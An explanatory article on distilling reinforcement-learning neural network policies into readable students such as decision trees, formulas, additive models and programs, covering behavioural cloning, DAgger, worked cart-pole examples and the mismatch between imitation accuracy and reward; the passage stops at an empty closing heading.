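# Distilling interpretable policies from neural networks, and the objective mismatch problem

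## What is policy distillation, and why copy a network into something simpler?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a robot or a video game character. The program receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts it to make their total as large as possible. In most current work the program is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. A trained network may control very well, but a person who inspects it sees only these numbers, with no readable explanation of its decisions.

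Policy distillation trains a new model, the student, to choose the same actions as such a network, the teacher (also called the oracle or the expert). When the student is a decision tree, a formula or a short program, a person can read it, check it and sometimes prove things about it.

### Control as a decision process

Cart-pole, a standard toy problem, can introduce the vocabulary. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a frictionless track, and the controller has to keep the pole up by pushing the cart left or right. In the version documented on the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, the controller observes four numbers at each step: the cart's position $s_1$ and velocity $s_2$, and the pole's angle $s_3$ and angular velocity $s_4$. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees from vertical, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre,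 or 500 steps have passed.

Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In cart-pole, how the cart reached its current four numbers doesn't affect what happens next.

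A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action for each state. Some policies are deterministic; others give each action a probability. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, sets out the usual definitions of what a policy is worth. If a policy produces the trajectory $\tau$ of states and actions, with rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, the return is their sum, and the policy's expected return is $J(\pi)$:

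$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r_t, \qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

When the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=1$ and a fixed time limit, the return in cart-pole is the number of steps before the episode ends. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest $J$.

Three further quantities apply to single states and actions. The value of a state is the expected return from there on. The Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action first and following the policy afterwards, and the advantage is the difference between the two:

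$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)\mid s_0=s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)\mid s_0=s,\,a_0=a]$$

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

If the pole leans eleven degrees to the right, a good policy pushes right and keeps it up for another 300 steps, whereas one push to the left ends the episode two steps later. The value of the state is 300 and the Q-value of pushing left is 2, so the advantage of pushing left is 2 − 300 = −298. When the pole is nearly upright, the same wrong push has an advantage close to zero, because the next push corrects it.

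The last definition concerns which states come up at all. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, define the state distribution over an episode of $T$ steps as

$$d^{\pi}(s)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}d^{\pi}_t(s), \qquad d^{\pi}_t(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s\mid s',\pi(s'))\,d^{\pi}_{t-1}(s')$$

where $d^{\pi}_t(s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$, beginning from the starting distribution at $t=0$. The policy appears inside the formula, so a different policy generally means different states. A skilled cart-pole controller hardly ever meets a pole at ten degrees. A clumsy one may meet it in every episode.

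### Four kinds of student

A decision tree is a cascade of comparisons that ends in an action. In an axis-aligned tree, each comparison sets one state variable against one threshold. A small one for cart-pole might look like this:

```
if pole angle <= 0:
    if angular velocity <= 0.5:   push left
    else:                         push right
else:
    if angular velocity <= -0.5:  push left
    else:                         push right
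```

This policy pushes the cart towards the side the pole leans to, unless the pole is already swinging back quickly. The longest path has two comparisons, so the tree has depth 2. Bastani and colleagues found that a single comparison was enough to earn the full reward of 200 on a variant of cart-pole in which the cart also had to travel to the right.

A formula can also choose the action. One such policy computes $a = 10s_3 + s_4$ and pushes the cart right when $a$ is positive and left when it is negative. If the pole leans 0.03 radians to the right and is swinging back at 0.4 radians per second, then $a = 0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$, so the formula pushes the cart left. The tree above pushes it right, because −0.4 is greater than −0.5. The formula divides the states along a slanted line, which an axis-aligned tree can only approximate with a staircase of comparisons. No tree of depth 2 will agree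 with this formula everywhere, however long it is trained. The student class, which is the set of policies the student can be (such as all trees of depth 2), therefore limits how good a copy can be.

Networks can also be distilled into formulas that don't resemble physics. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) copies the networks that steer grazing creatures in an artificial-life simulation. One resulting policy, in effect, moves the creature in the direction with the most grass, provided the amount of grass there exceeds the creature's age on a normalised scale. This policy chose the same action as the network on 509 of 512 random inputs.

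An additive model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results:

$$a=\beta_0+f_1(s_1)+f_2(s_2)+f_3(s_3)+f_4(s_4)$$

The cart-pole formula is the special case where two of the curves are flat at zero and the other two are straight lines. In general the curves can bend, and a person reads each one from a plot. Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, fitted models of this type to networks that made a simulated four-legged robot walk, trot, pace and bound. Their version also allows terms $f_{i,j}(s_i,s_j)$ for pairs of variables, and each term is in effect a learned lookup table.

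Programs add branching and memory. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs to drive a car in a racing simulator. Their policy for the accelerator comes to this, with engine speed on the simulator's own scale:

```
target = 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the track axis, else 0.40
error  = target - engine speed
accelerator = 3.97 * error
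            + 0.01 * (sum of the last five errors)
            + 48.79 * (previous engine speed - current engine speed)
```

The program uses a PID controller, a standard feedback rule that responds to the current error, its running total and its rate of change. It has this form because Verma and colleagues restricted the search to programs that switch between such controllers. The search had to find the constants and the switching condition. The program reads two of the 29 available sensors.

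### Working the policy by hand

In all four examples, a person with a pencil can work out the action from the state. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls this simulatability. A model is simulatable if someone can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton adds that this can refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one decision, because a large model may need little work for each decision. For example, the trees of depth 15 in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) have about 1,800 comparisons each. Choosing an action takes at most 15 of them, but the whole tree is too large for a person to keep in mind.

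Whether a model is interpretable therefore depends on its size as much as its type. Lipton denies that trees and linear models are inherently interpretable, and points out that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. Additive models with many curves are a borderline case. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts them as decomposable, meaning that a person can study each part separately, even where working through the whole model is tedious. The inputs must also be meaningful to the reader. When Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree for the Atari game Pong, its inputs were seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. A reader would have learned very little from a threshold on the brightness of one pixel.

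Distilling a policy differs from post-hoc explanation, which leaves the network as it is and adds something on top, such as a heat map of the pixels that most influenced a decision. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, object that such explanations cannot capture the full complexity of the model and can mislead the people who rely on them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, goes further and argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable in themselves. A distilled policy only partly meets this standard. It states exactly how the student chooses its actions, but it is still a post-hoc explanation of the teacher and holds only where the two agents agree.

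### From model compression to readable policies

The idea is older than deep learning. In the 1990s, researchers extracted if-then rules from small trained networks. A second line of work aimed to make models smaller and faster. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) traces it to Bucila and colleagues, who in 2006 trained a single network to reproduce the outputs of a large collection of models. Ba and Caruana later copied deep networks into shallow ones, and Hinton and colleagues named the technique distillation.

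Rusu and colleagues applied distillation to reinforcement learning. Their teachers were deep Q-networks, which estimate a Q-value for each possible action from the screen of an Atari game, and their students were also networks. Across ten games, students with a fifteenth of the teacher's parameters scored about as well as the teacher, and students a quarter of its size scored better. The smallest students, at 4% of the teacher's size, reached 84% of its score.

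What the student copied from the teacher greatly affected its score. In the game Breakout, a student trained to match the teacher's Q-values by squared error scored only 34% of the teacher's points, even though training made that error small. A student trained to match a sharpened version of the teacher's preferences among actions scored 95%. Rusu and colleagues attribute this gap to the many states in which the best action's Q-value is only slightly higher than the others, because squared error gives almost no weight to these small differences even though they determine the move. In Q*bert, however, every student outscored its teacher, whichever loss it was trained on.

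Engineers still use the term in this original sense. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) shrinks a policy to fit the hardware of a mobile phone network. But shrinking a network doesn't make it readable, and the smallest of Rusu and colleagues' student networks still had 62,000 parameters. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues kept the neural teacher but used a decision tree as the student, and Verma and colleagues used a program.

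### Why not train the simple policy from the start?

The usual training methods do not suit simple policies well. Policy-gradient algorithms nudge each parameter in the direction that raises the expected return, which requires the policy's output to change smoothly with its parameters. In a decision tree, shifting a threshold slightly leaves the action unchanged in most states but flips it in a few. Programs are harder still, because there is no small step between one operator and another. Verma and colleagues observe that return can vary irregularly between neighbouring programs. Distance from a network's outputs is an easier target than return, because return adds up the consequences of a long run of decisions.

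The network already solves the task, and a simple policy that also solves it may exist but be hard to find. Bastani and colleagues also tried training a tree on cart-pole by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. After 200,000 practice runs, it had reached a reward of 104 out of 200, on a task that a tree with one comparison can solve perfectly. Rusu and colleagues similarly suspected that a large network learns faster, but that the finished policy does not need all of its capacity.

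Copying also turns control into supervised learning, which means fitting a model to labelled examples. The teacher supplies the correct action for each state, and standard software fits the student. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) used off-the-shelf routines to fit their trees and linear policies. The student can also need far less data than the teacher. Acero and Li trained each teacher on about 205 hours of simulated walking and each student on ten minutes. A teacher is not always necessary, however. Vos and Verwer optimise small trees directly for return, and *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021) does the same for formulas, though it uses a trained network when a task has several action dimensions.

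### Replacing the network or understanding it

People copy a network either to replace it or to understand it, and they often don't say which. If the student is a replacement, it takes control and the network is no longer used. A student meant for understanding serves as a description of what the network does, while the network stays in control.

A tree can be a good replacement for a network but a misleading description of it, as one of Bastani and colleagues' experiments shows. They extracted a tree of 31 nodes for a simplified Pong and used an automated solver to check whether the tree could ever lose. They found that when the ball started near the edge, the paddle oscillated and might miss. They added one node at the top of the tree, ran the solver again and proved that the repaired tree never loses. This is an excellent result for a replacement. But the original network did not have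 this fault, so anyone using the extracted tree as a description of the network would have learned something false, and the proof does not cover the network.

A student that describes the teacher needs fidelity, meaning its actions match the teacher's on a stated set of states, while one that replaces the teacher needs a high return. The objective mismatch is that the student trains to match the teacher, but its users judge it by its return. A student can match the teacher in nearly every state and still lose most of the reward because it acts differently in the few others.

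## How is an interpretable policy fitted to a trained network?

Most researchers first choose the input variables for the interpretable policy (the student). They then collect states, label each with the trained network's (the teacher's) action, and fit the student to these examples. Many then run the student in the environment, collect more states, refit the student, and keep the best of several fits.

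### Choosing the variables

The student can read different inputs from the teacher. Networks that play Atari games usually receive the screen's pixels, so Kohler and colleagues used versions of the games that list the objects on the screen instead. Someone has to write the software that extracts this list, and the list must contain everything the teacher's decisions depend on. If two screens produce the same list but the teacher acts differently on them, a student that reads only the list can't match both actions.

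Controllers of mobile phone networks have a similar problem because they receive many technical measurements for every phone. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had experts define nine concepts for two control tasks, such as the load on a neighbouring cell, and list the measurements that belong to each. A small neural network then turns each concept's measurements into a value between 0 and 1. The student's rules use words an operator knows, but a neural network still does part of the calculation.

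### Collecting states and measuring agreement

The simplest way to collect examples is to let the teacher control the system and record each state with the action it took. Fitting a student to this record is behavioural cloning. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, for example, the record holds 100,000 pairs of states and actions from 1,000 episodes, and another 20,000 pairs serve to measure fidelity. Behavioural cloning looks for

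$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_T}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

where $\Pi$ is the student class, $d^{\pi_T}$ is the state distribution of the teacher $\pi_T$, and $\ell$ is an imitation loss, a number that grows as the student's action departs from the teacher's. The reward does not appear in this expression.

When there are only a few possible actions, the plainest loss is disagreement, which is 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they match. If both policies give probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares them in more detail:

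$$\ell_{\text{dis}}=\mathbf{1}\big[\pi(s)\neq\pi_T(s)\big], \qquad \ell_{\text{KL}}=\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_T(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Suppose the teacher pushes left with probability 0.9. A student that pushes left with probability 0.6 has a KL divergence of 0.23, and one that pushes left with probability 0.4 has a divergence of 0.55. If only the most likely actions are compared, the first student's disagreement with the teacher is 0 and the second's is 1. Cross-entropy, $-\sum_a \pi_T(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, differs from the KL divergence by an amount that depends only on the teacher, so minimising either gives the same student. Lu and colleagues use the KL divergence, but first divide the scores behind the probabilities by a temperature. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, so the less likely actions have more influence on the fit.

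For continuous actions, such as a force or a power level, the usual loss is the squared error $(\pi_T(s)-\pi(s))^2$. Suppose the student can't tell two equally common situations apart, and the teacher applies a force of +3 in one and −3 in the other. The single output with the lowest squared error is then 0, a force the teacher never uses in either situation.

### Growing a decision tree

CART (classification and regression trees), which Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, is the standard way to fit a tree. It works from the top down. For every variable, it tries a threshold between each pair of neighbouring values in the data and keeps the comparison that best separates the actions. To measure the separation, it usually computes the Gini impurity of each resulting group,

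$$G = 1-\sum_{k}p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of examples in the group with action $k$. A group with only one action has impurity 0, and an even mixture of two actions has impurity 0.5.

Take the cart-pole formula from the previous section as the teacher. It pushes right when ten times the pole's angle plus its angular velocity is positive. Here are eight states with its labels:

| State | Angle (rad) | Angular velocity (rad/s) | Teacher's push |
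|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.06 | 0.2 | left |
| B | −0.04 | −0.3 | left |
| C | −0.03 | 0.5 | right |
| D | −0.01 | −0.2 | left |
| E | 0.01 | 0.3 | right |
| F | 0.02 | −0.4 | left |
| G | 0.04 | 0.1 | right |
| H | 0.05 | −0.1 | right |

With four pushes each way, the impurity is $1-0.5^2-0.5^2=0.5$. Splitting at an angle of 0 puts A to D on one side (three left, one right) and E to H on the other (one left, three right). Each group has impurity $1-0.75^2-0.25^2=0.375$, so the average is 0.375. Splitting at an angular velocity of −0.15 does better. States B, D and F fall below the threshold and all have the label "left", so their impurity is 0. The other five have one left and four right, which gives $1-0.2^2-0.8^2=0.32$. Weighted by the size of the groups, the average is

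$$\tfrac{3}{8}\times 0+\tfrac{5}{8}\times 0.32=0.20$$

No other threshold on either variable gets below 0.33, so CART makes this the first comparison. It then treats each group in the same way. The group B, D, F needs no further work, and in the other group a threshold of −0.045 on the angle separates A from the rest:

```
if angular velocity <= -0.15:   push left
else:
    if pole angle <= -0.045:    push left
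    else:                       push right
```

The tree agrees with the teacher on all eight states. CART chooses each split without accounting for later ones, so it can miss a smaller tree that begins with a less promising split. It also keeps splitting as long as it can lower the impurity, which can happen even when both halves end in the same action. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) allowed their trees up to 1,024 final branches, called leaves. The cart-pole tree grew far larger than the task required, and they could later cut it to six leaves without losing performance. Most researchers therefore fix a maximum depth or number of leaves in advance.

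For continuous actions, CART minimizes squared error instead of impurity, and each leaf outputs the average of the teacher's actions in it. *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the software library scikit-learn, calls the result a piecewise constant approximation, because the output is constant within a leaf and jumps at its border.

### Why the student needs its own data

The small tree is less reliable for states outside the table. Suppose the pole leans 0.08 radians to the right and swings back at 0.25 radians per second. The teacher computes $0.8-0.25=0.55$ and pushes right. The tree pushes left, because −0.25 is below its threshold of −0.15. That push slows the pole's return to upright, so the pole spends longer at angles that the teacher's data doesn't cover.

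Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe this as the basic weakness of behavioural cloning. Standard supervised learning assumes that the examples in training and in use come from the same distribution. In control, the student's own actions determine which states come next. One mistake can lead to states unlike any in the training data, where further mistakes are more likely. Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

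1. Run the teacher for some episodes and record the states it visits, each with the teacher's action.
2. Fit a student to these examples.
3. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
4. Label those states with the actions the teacher would have taken there, and add them to the earlier examples.
5. Fit a new student to all the examples collected so far.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a chosen number of rounds.
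7. Test all the students and keep the best.

In the cart-pole example, one round might add the state with angle 0.08, angular velocity −0.25 and label "right". The old first comparison now has an average impurity of 0.34. A threshold of 0.03 on the angle has 0.30, the lowest available, so CART builds a different tree:

```
if pole angle > 0.03:             push right
else:
    if angular velocity <= 0.25:  push left
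    else:                         push right
```

This tree matches all nine labels, but it has a new fault. When the pole leans 0.08 radians to the left and swings back at 0.3 radians per second, the teacher pushes left and the tree pushes right. Further rounds would reach that state too.

A single new example changed every comparison in the tree, so a later student may control worse than an earlier one despite being trained on more data. This is a good reason to finish by testing the students and choosing among them. Bastani and colleagues, in their 2018 work on verifiable policies, kept the best tree from all rounds, whereas the algorithm of Kohler and colleagues returns the last student. If the test measures return, the reward affects the result only through this choice.

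Early students can perform so badly that they mostly visit states a competent student would never reach. Ross and colleagues therefore allow the teacher to choose the action with probability $\beta_i$ in round $i$, with the student choosing otherwise. This probability starts at 1 and can shrink gradually, though they found that dropping it to 0 after the first round often works best.

Acero and Li needed a more gradual transition from teacher to student control for their four-legged robot. At first the teacher took every action, then every second one, and by the end of the 30 episodes only every eighth. Without this schedule, the distilled gaits were unstable. The students never had sole control during training, but the robot still walked steadily when an additive model controlled it alone.

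Kohler and colleagues fitted roughly 40,000 student policies in the largest comparison of behavioural cloning with DAgger. They used a single algorithm that divides a fixed number of samples among rounds. It is behavioural cloning when run for one round and DAgger when run for several, and a further option weights states by how damaging a mistake there could be. On classic control tasks and simulated robots, DAgger's students earned higher rewards than those from behavioural cloning. They think this is probably because DAgger trains the student on the states it will visit.

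### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression fits a formula without fixing its shape beforehand. *Teaching the Teacher* (2025) describes it as a search through the space of mathematical expressions for the one that best fits a dataset, usually done by genetic programming. Genetic programming starts with random formulas and measures each one's error on the teacher's data. It keeps the better ones and changes them, for instance by altering a constant, replacing a plus with a times, or swapping parts between two formulas. It repeats this process many times.

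Suppose the data for the eight cart-pole states recorded the teacher's numerical output, $10s_3+s_4$, and not just the direction of the push. A candidate $a=10s_3$ would have an average squared error of 0.086. If a random change added $s_4$, the error would fall to zero and the new formula would replace the old one.

With real networks the error rarely reaches zero, and longer formulas nearly always fit a little better. The software therefore returns a list of the best-fitting formula of each length, and someone must choose among them. *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations* (2026), which distils networks that speed up a type of algebraic calculation, uses a common rule. It considers only formulas whose error is at most 1.5 times the lowest on the list, then picks the one that reduces error the most for the length it adds. The 1.5 threshold is a convention and isn't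 based on how well the formula performs as a policy.

Lu and colleagues replaced the random changes with a neural network that proposes formulas and gradually shifts towards those with high scores. Earlier work with this method scored each formula by the reward it earned in the environment. They considered this too dangerous on a working phone network, where trying out bad formulas would disrupt calls and data, and scored formulas by agreement with the teacher instead:

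$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+\text{mean squared error}}$$

The objective mismatch here was deliberate, for safety. With an additional safety layer that corrected or replaced risky actions, the formula for one task earned 78% of its teacher's reward, and the set of if-then rules for the other earned 87%.

A compact formula may fail to capture a complicated policy. Acero and Li measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the teacher's actions that the student reproduces, where 1 is a perfect match. Their additive models had an $R^2$ of 0.96 to 0.99 on the four gaits, while the formulas had an $R^2$ of 0.66 to 0.73 and could not keep the robot going for more than a couple of strides. Longer searches might have found better formulas, but searching was already slow.

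### Fitting an additive model

The explainable boosting machine, which Acero and Li used for their additive models, builds each variable's curve from many small trees. As *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes, the procedure fits a shallow tree to the model's remaining errors using only one variable, then adds the result to that variable's curve. It does the same for each of the other variables in turn, then starts again with the first. Because each tree uses only one variable, all the trees for that variable add up to a single curve. Rotating through the variables also helps when two of them are correlated, since it prevents the whole effect from being assigned to one before the other is fitted. The procedure then adds tables for the most useful pairs of variables.

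Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, compared such models with trees. Their teacher adjusts the output of a Belgian offshore wind farm minute by minute, because the operator pays a penalty when the farm's deviation from its schedule worsens an imbalance in the grid. They fitted the students by minimizing squared error. The table gives the fit and the resulting cost in euros per megawatt of capacity per quarter-hour.

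| Controller | $R^2$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 3.22 |
| Tree, depth 2 | 0.38 | 1.21 |
| Tree, depth 3 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Additive model, all terms | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Additive model, terms chosen by experts | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Teacher | – | 0.21 |

The additive model fits better than either tree and has a lower cost. None of the fits is close, and even an ensemble of trees too large to read reached a fit of only 0.72. The full additive model still cut the cost by 89%, compared with 93% for the teacher.

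The version with fewer terms came from discussing the curves with experts. One curve in the full model raised the farm's output whenever it had already produced more than scheduled in the current period. This makes sense if the farm is continuing a deliberate strategy. But a surplus can also come from an error in the wind forecast, and then the rule would push the farm further off schedule whatever the grid needed. Bruninx and colleagues replaced the curve with a term that accounts for the forecast error. They kept one curve and six pairs, compared with five curves and ten pairs in the full model. They accepted the higher cost to get a policy they could justify to the grid operator.

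### What better data and variables can do

The eight cart-pole states also show how much a well-chosen variable can simplify a tree. If we add a column for the angle plus 0.1 times the angular velocity, its value is negative in all four states labelled "left" and positive in all four labelled "right", so CART needs only one comparison, with a threshold of 0. This tree matches the teacher in every possible state because the factor 0.1 reproduces the teacher's formula. With a neural teacher, a person has to guess such a combination from knowledge of the task.

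Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, used exactly this kind of variable on the inverted pendulum, a version of cart-pole in which the controller chooses any force between −3 and 3. They call the variable pole urgency and define it as

$$P_{\text{urgency}}=\theta+K_d\,\dot\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle, $\dot\theta$ the angular velocity and $K_d$ a fixed weight. One threshold on it draws a slanted border.

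They also added random noise to the teacher's actions while collecting states, because the teacher balances so well that the pole almost never comes close to falling in ordinary runs. The noise pushed the pole close to falling, so the data included the teacher's recoveries. They gave extra weight to the start of each episode, before the pole has settled. This broadens the set of states without running the student, although the noise won't necessarily lead to the same states as the student's own mistakes.

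The resulting depth-7 tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, as the teacher did. But a tree of this depth has at most 128 leaves, so it can output at most 128 different forces. The teacher applied small, smooth corrections, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right, and its pole rocked between two angles without coming to rest. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that such switching could cause severe wear in a physical machine, and suggest smoothing the output with a filter. The return does not reflect this problem, because the reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up, however abruptly the force changes.

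The study includes no trees fitted without the noise or without the urgency variable, so nobody can tell how much either contributed. Fifty successes in a row are not the mathematical proof of stability that the study describes, since they are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The reported rocking motion of about 0.5 radians to either side can't be right, because an episode ends at 0.209 radians.

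Filtering the data can matter as much as adding to it. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, copied a network that reroutes electricity in a small simulated grid. Such a grid usually needs no intervention, so they stored only states in which some power line carried more than 85% of its limit. For each state they sampled three actions from the network's action probabilities, so the same state could appear with contradictory labels.

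Their tree of 100 leaves chose the teacher's most likely action in 78.3% of test states, but its average reward was 5,584 against the teacher's 4,530. A forest of 100 larger trees agreed in only 63.3% of states and earned almost the same reward as the single tree. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the forest blended the contradictory labels while the small tree chose the most common action. They attribute the gain over the teacher partly to the filtering and partly to the students' consistency, since the teacher samples its actions and sometimes takes a poor one. They didn't test these explanations separately, which they could have done by including a teacher that always took its most likely action.

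### What the procedure requires

DAgger needs a teacher that can supply an action for any state the student reaches, but it does not need access to the teacher's internal workings. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, distil a tree from the agent's states and actions alone, then pass the relevant branch to a language model that explains the decision. Because they use DAgger, a fixed log of the agent's past behaviour would not be enough.

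Running an unfinished student also requires, in practice, a simulator, where its failures do no harm. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable, because models of the physics exist for most real robots. Markets are harder to simulate. Bruninx and colleagues had to reproduce the Belgian grid operator's price calculation, because a large wind farm affects the price it responds to, and historical prices alone would not include that effect.

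Without a simulator, researchers can still query the teacher on states that it did not visit. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026), which distils a network that manages the risk of stock options, adds states away from the historical path to its training set. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, generate new states as the tree grows. They estimate the distribution of the known states, draw new ones that satisfy all the comparisons leading to a given leaf, and label them with the teacher's action, so that deep branches no longer depend on a handful of examples. On a task in which a car must climb out of a valley, this raised fidelity from 78.6% with ordinary CART to 81.3%, and on a pendulum task it cut the squared error from 1.66 to 0.56. But the generated states resemble the original data, so a student that drifts far from that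 data will still reach states where nobody has compared it with the teacher.

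## Why can an accurate copy earn much less reward?

Landajuela and colleagues, in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning*, call the gap between matching a teacher and earning reward an objective mismatch. In model-based reinforcement learning, the same phrase refers to the gap between how well a learned model predicts the environment and how well a controller built on it performs. A student that copies the teacher's every action earns the teacher's return, but once it deviates, the number of deviations is a poor guide to how much reward it loses.

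### The return lost at each step

An exact formula connects the student's individual actions to the return it loses. For an undiscounted episode of $T$ steps, let $V_t(s)$ and $Q_t(s,a)$ be the teacher's value and Q-value at step $t$. They depend on $t$ because less reward remains to be earned later in the episode.

Now let the student $\pi$ control the system. It passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and collects the rewards $r_0, \dots, r_{T-1}$. Nothing remains to be earned after the last step, so $V_T(s_T)=0$, and the teacher's value of the starting state equals a sum in which all the intermediate terms cancel:

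$$V_0(s_0)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V_t(s_t)-V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big]$$

Subtracting the student's rewards from both sides gives

$$V_0(s_0)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big[V_t(s_t)-\big(r_t+V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\big)\Big]$$

The last step is to average over many episodes. The left side becomes the teacher's expected return minus the student's, since both start from the same states. On the right, the average of $r_t+V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$ after the student's action is by definition the Q-value of that action. The result is the performance difference identity:

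$$J(\pi_T)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}_t}\big[V_t(s)-Q_t(s,\pi(s))\big]$$

Each term is the cost of letting the student choose one action and then handing control back to the teacher. Ross and colleagues prove the identity by letting the student act for the first few steps and the teacher for the rest, then moving the handover one step later at a time and adding up the changes in cost.

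In the cart-pole example from the first section, pushing the wrong way when the pole leans eleven degrees loses 298 steps. If the student gets into that state in one episode out of ten and always pushes the wrong way there, it loses about 30 steps per episode on average. When the pole is near upright, the student could push the wrong way dozens of times per episode and lose almost nothing, as long as the next push can correct each mistake.

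A term can also be negative if the teacher is not optimal, because the student's action may then be better than the teacher's. With enough of these improvements, the student outscores its teacher, as the small tree did on Dmitruka and Freivalds' power grid. If the teacher is optimal, no term is negative, so nothing offsets the reward the student loses by choosing worse actions.

### What imitation measures instead

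The identity averages over the states the student visits, but the behavioural cloning loss averages over the states the teacher visits. A skilled teacher's record has few examples of a pole leaning eleven degrees, so a mistake in that state barely affects the loss.

Cloning with the disagreement loss also weights every mistake equally. Each mistake counts as 1, instead of as the expected reward it loses, $V_t(s)-Q_t(s,\pi(s))$, so a push that ends the episode counts exactly as much as one that makes no difference. If a small tree can't get both a state where the push matters and a state where it doesn't right, it will get the harmless state right whenever that state is more common.

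Training on squared error also averages the teacher's actions, as the previous section showed with forces of +3 and −3, and the average can be much worse than either action. Suppose a car approaches a fork in the road. The teacher steers left (−1) if the car is left of the centre line and right (+1) if it is right of it, but a small tree puts both situations in one leaf. If they are equally common, the output with the lowest squared error is 0, which steers the car into the barrier between the two roads. An output of +1 has twice the squared error, but the car always takes the right-hand road and loses no reward. A student trained by cross-entropy would give each turn a probability of one half. This works if the student samples a turn once and keeps to it, but not if it samples again at every step, because the car then weaves from side to side.

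DAgger corrects only the choice of training states. It still weights every mistake equally, and a regression tree fitted by squared error still predicts the average of the training targets in each leaf.

### When the mismatch does no harm

Suppose the student class contains a policy identical to the teacher, and there is enough data to find it. That policy has zero disagreement and zero squared error, and every term of the identity is zero. Weighting mistakes differently changes nothing, because the student makes none. The choice of states doesn't matter either, because a student that always acts like the teacher visits the same states.

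Getting enough data is hard when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs control tasks in which the student's error on the teacher's states is small, but the resulting loss of reward grows exponentially with episode length, and recording longer demonstrations does not help.

If the student's policy class does not contain the teacher's policy, every student makes some mistakes, and the loss determines which ones. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) analyzes a closely related case, in which the student's inputs omit information that the teacher uses. For example, a list of the objects on an Atari screen might leave out such information. If the student therefore confuses states in which the teacher acts differently, and these states occur with nonzero probability, no amount of training can reduce the imitation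 loss to zero.

One example is an agent on a grid with obstacles. The teacher sees all the neighbouring cells, so it walks to the goal without turning. The student sees only the three cells in front of it, so it has to turn to look around. But the teacher's record contains no examples of turning, the behaviour the student needs most. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) adds that a student in this position learns only the statistical average of the teacher's actions, which can be strictly worse than the best policy available to it.

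A leaf of a decision tree has much the same effect as a missing sensor, because every state in the leaf receives the same action. A tree of limited depth has to merge some states, but unlike with a missing sensor, training can change which ones by moving the boundaries between leaves. Training with a loss that reflects the reward would merge states in which the same action does equally well, whereas training with disagreement or squared error merges states in which the teacher acts similarly.

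### Nine mistakes out of ten

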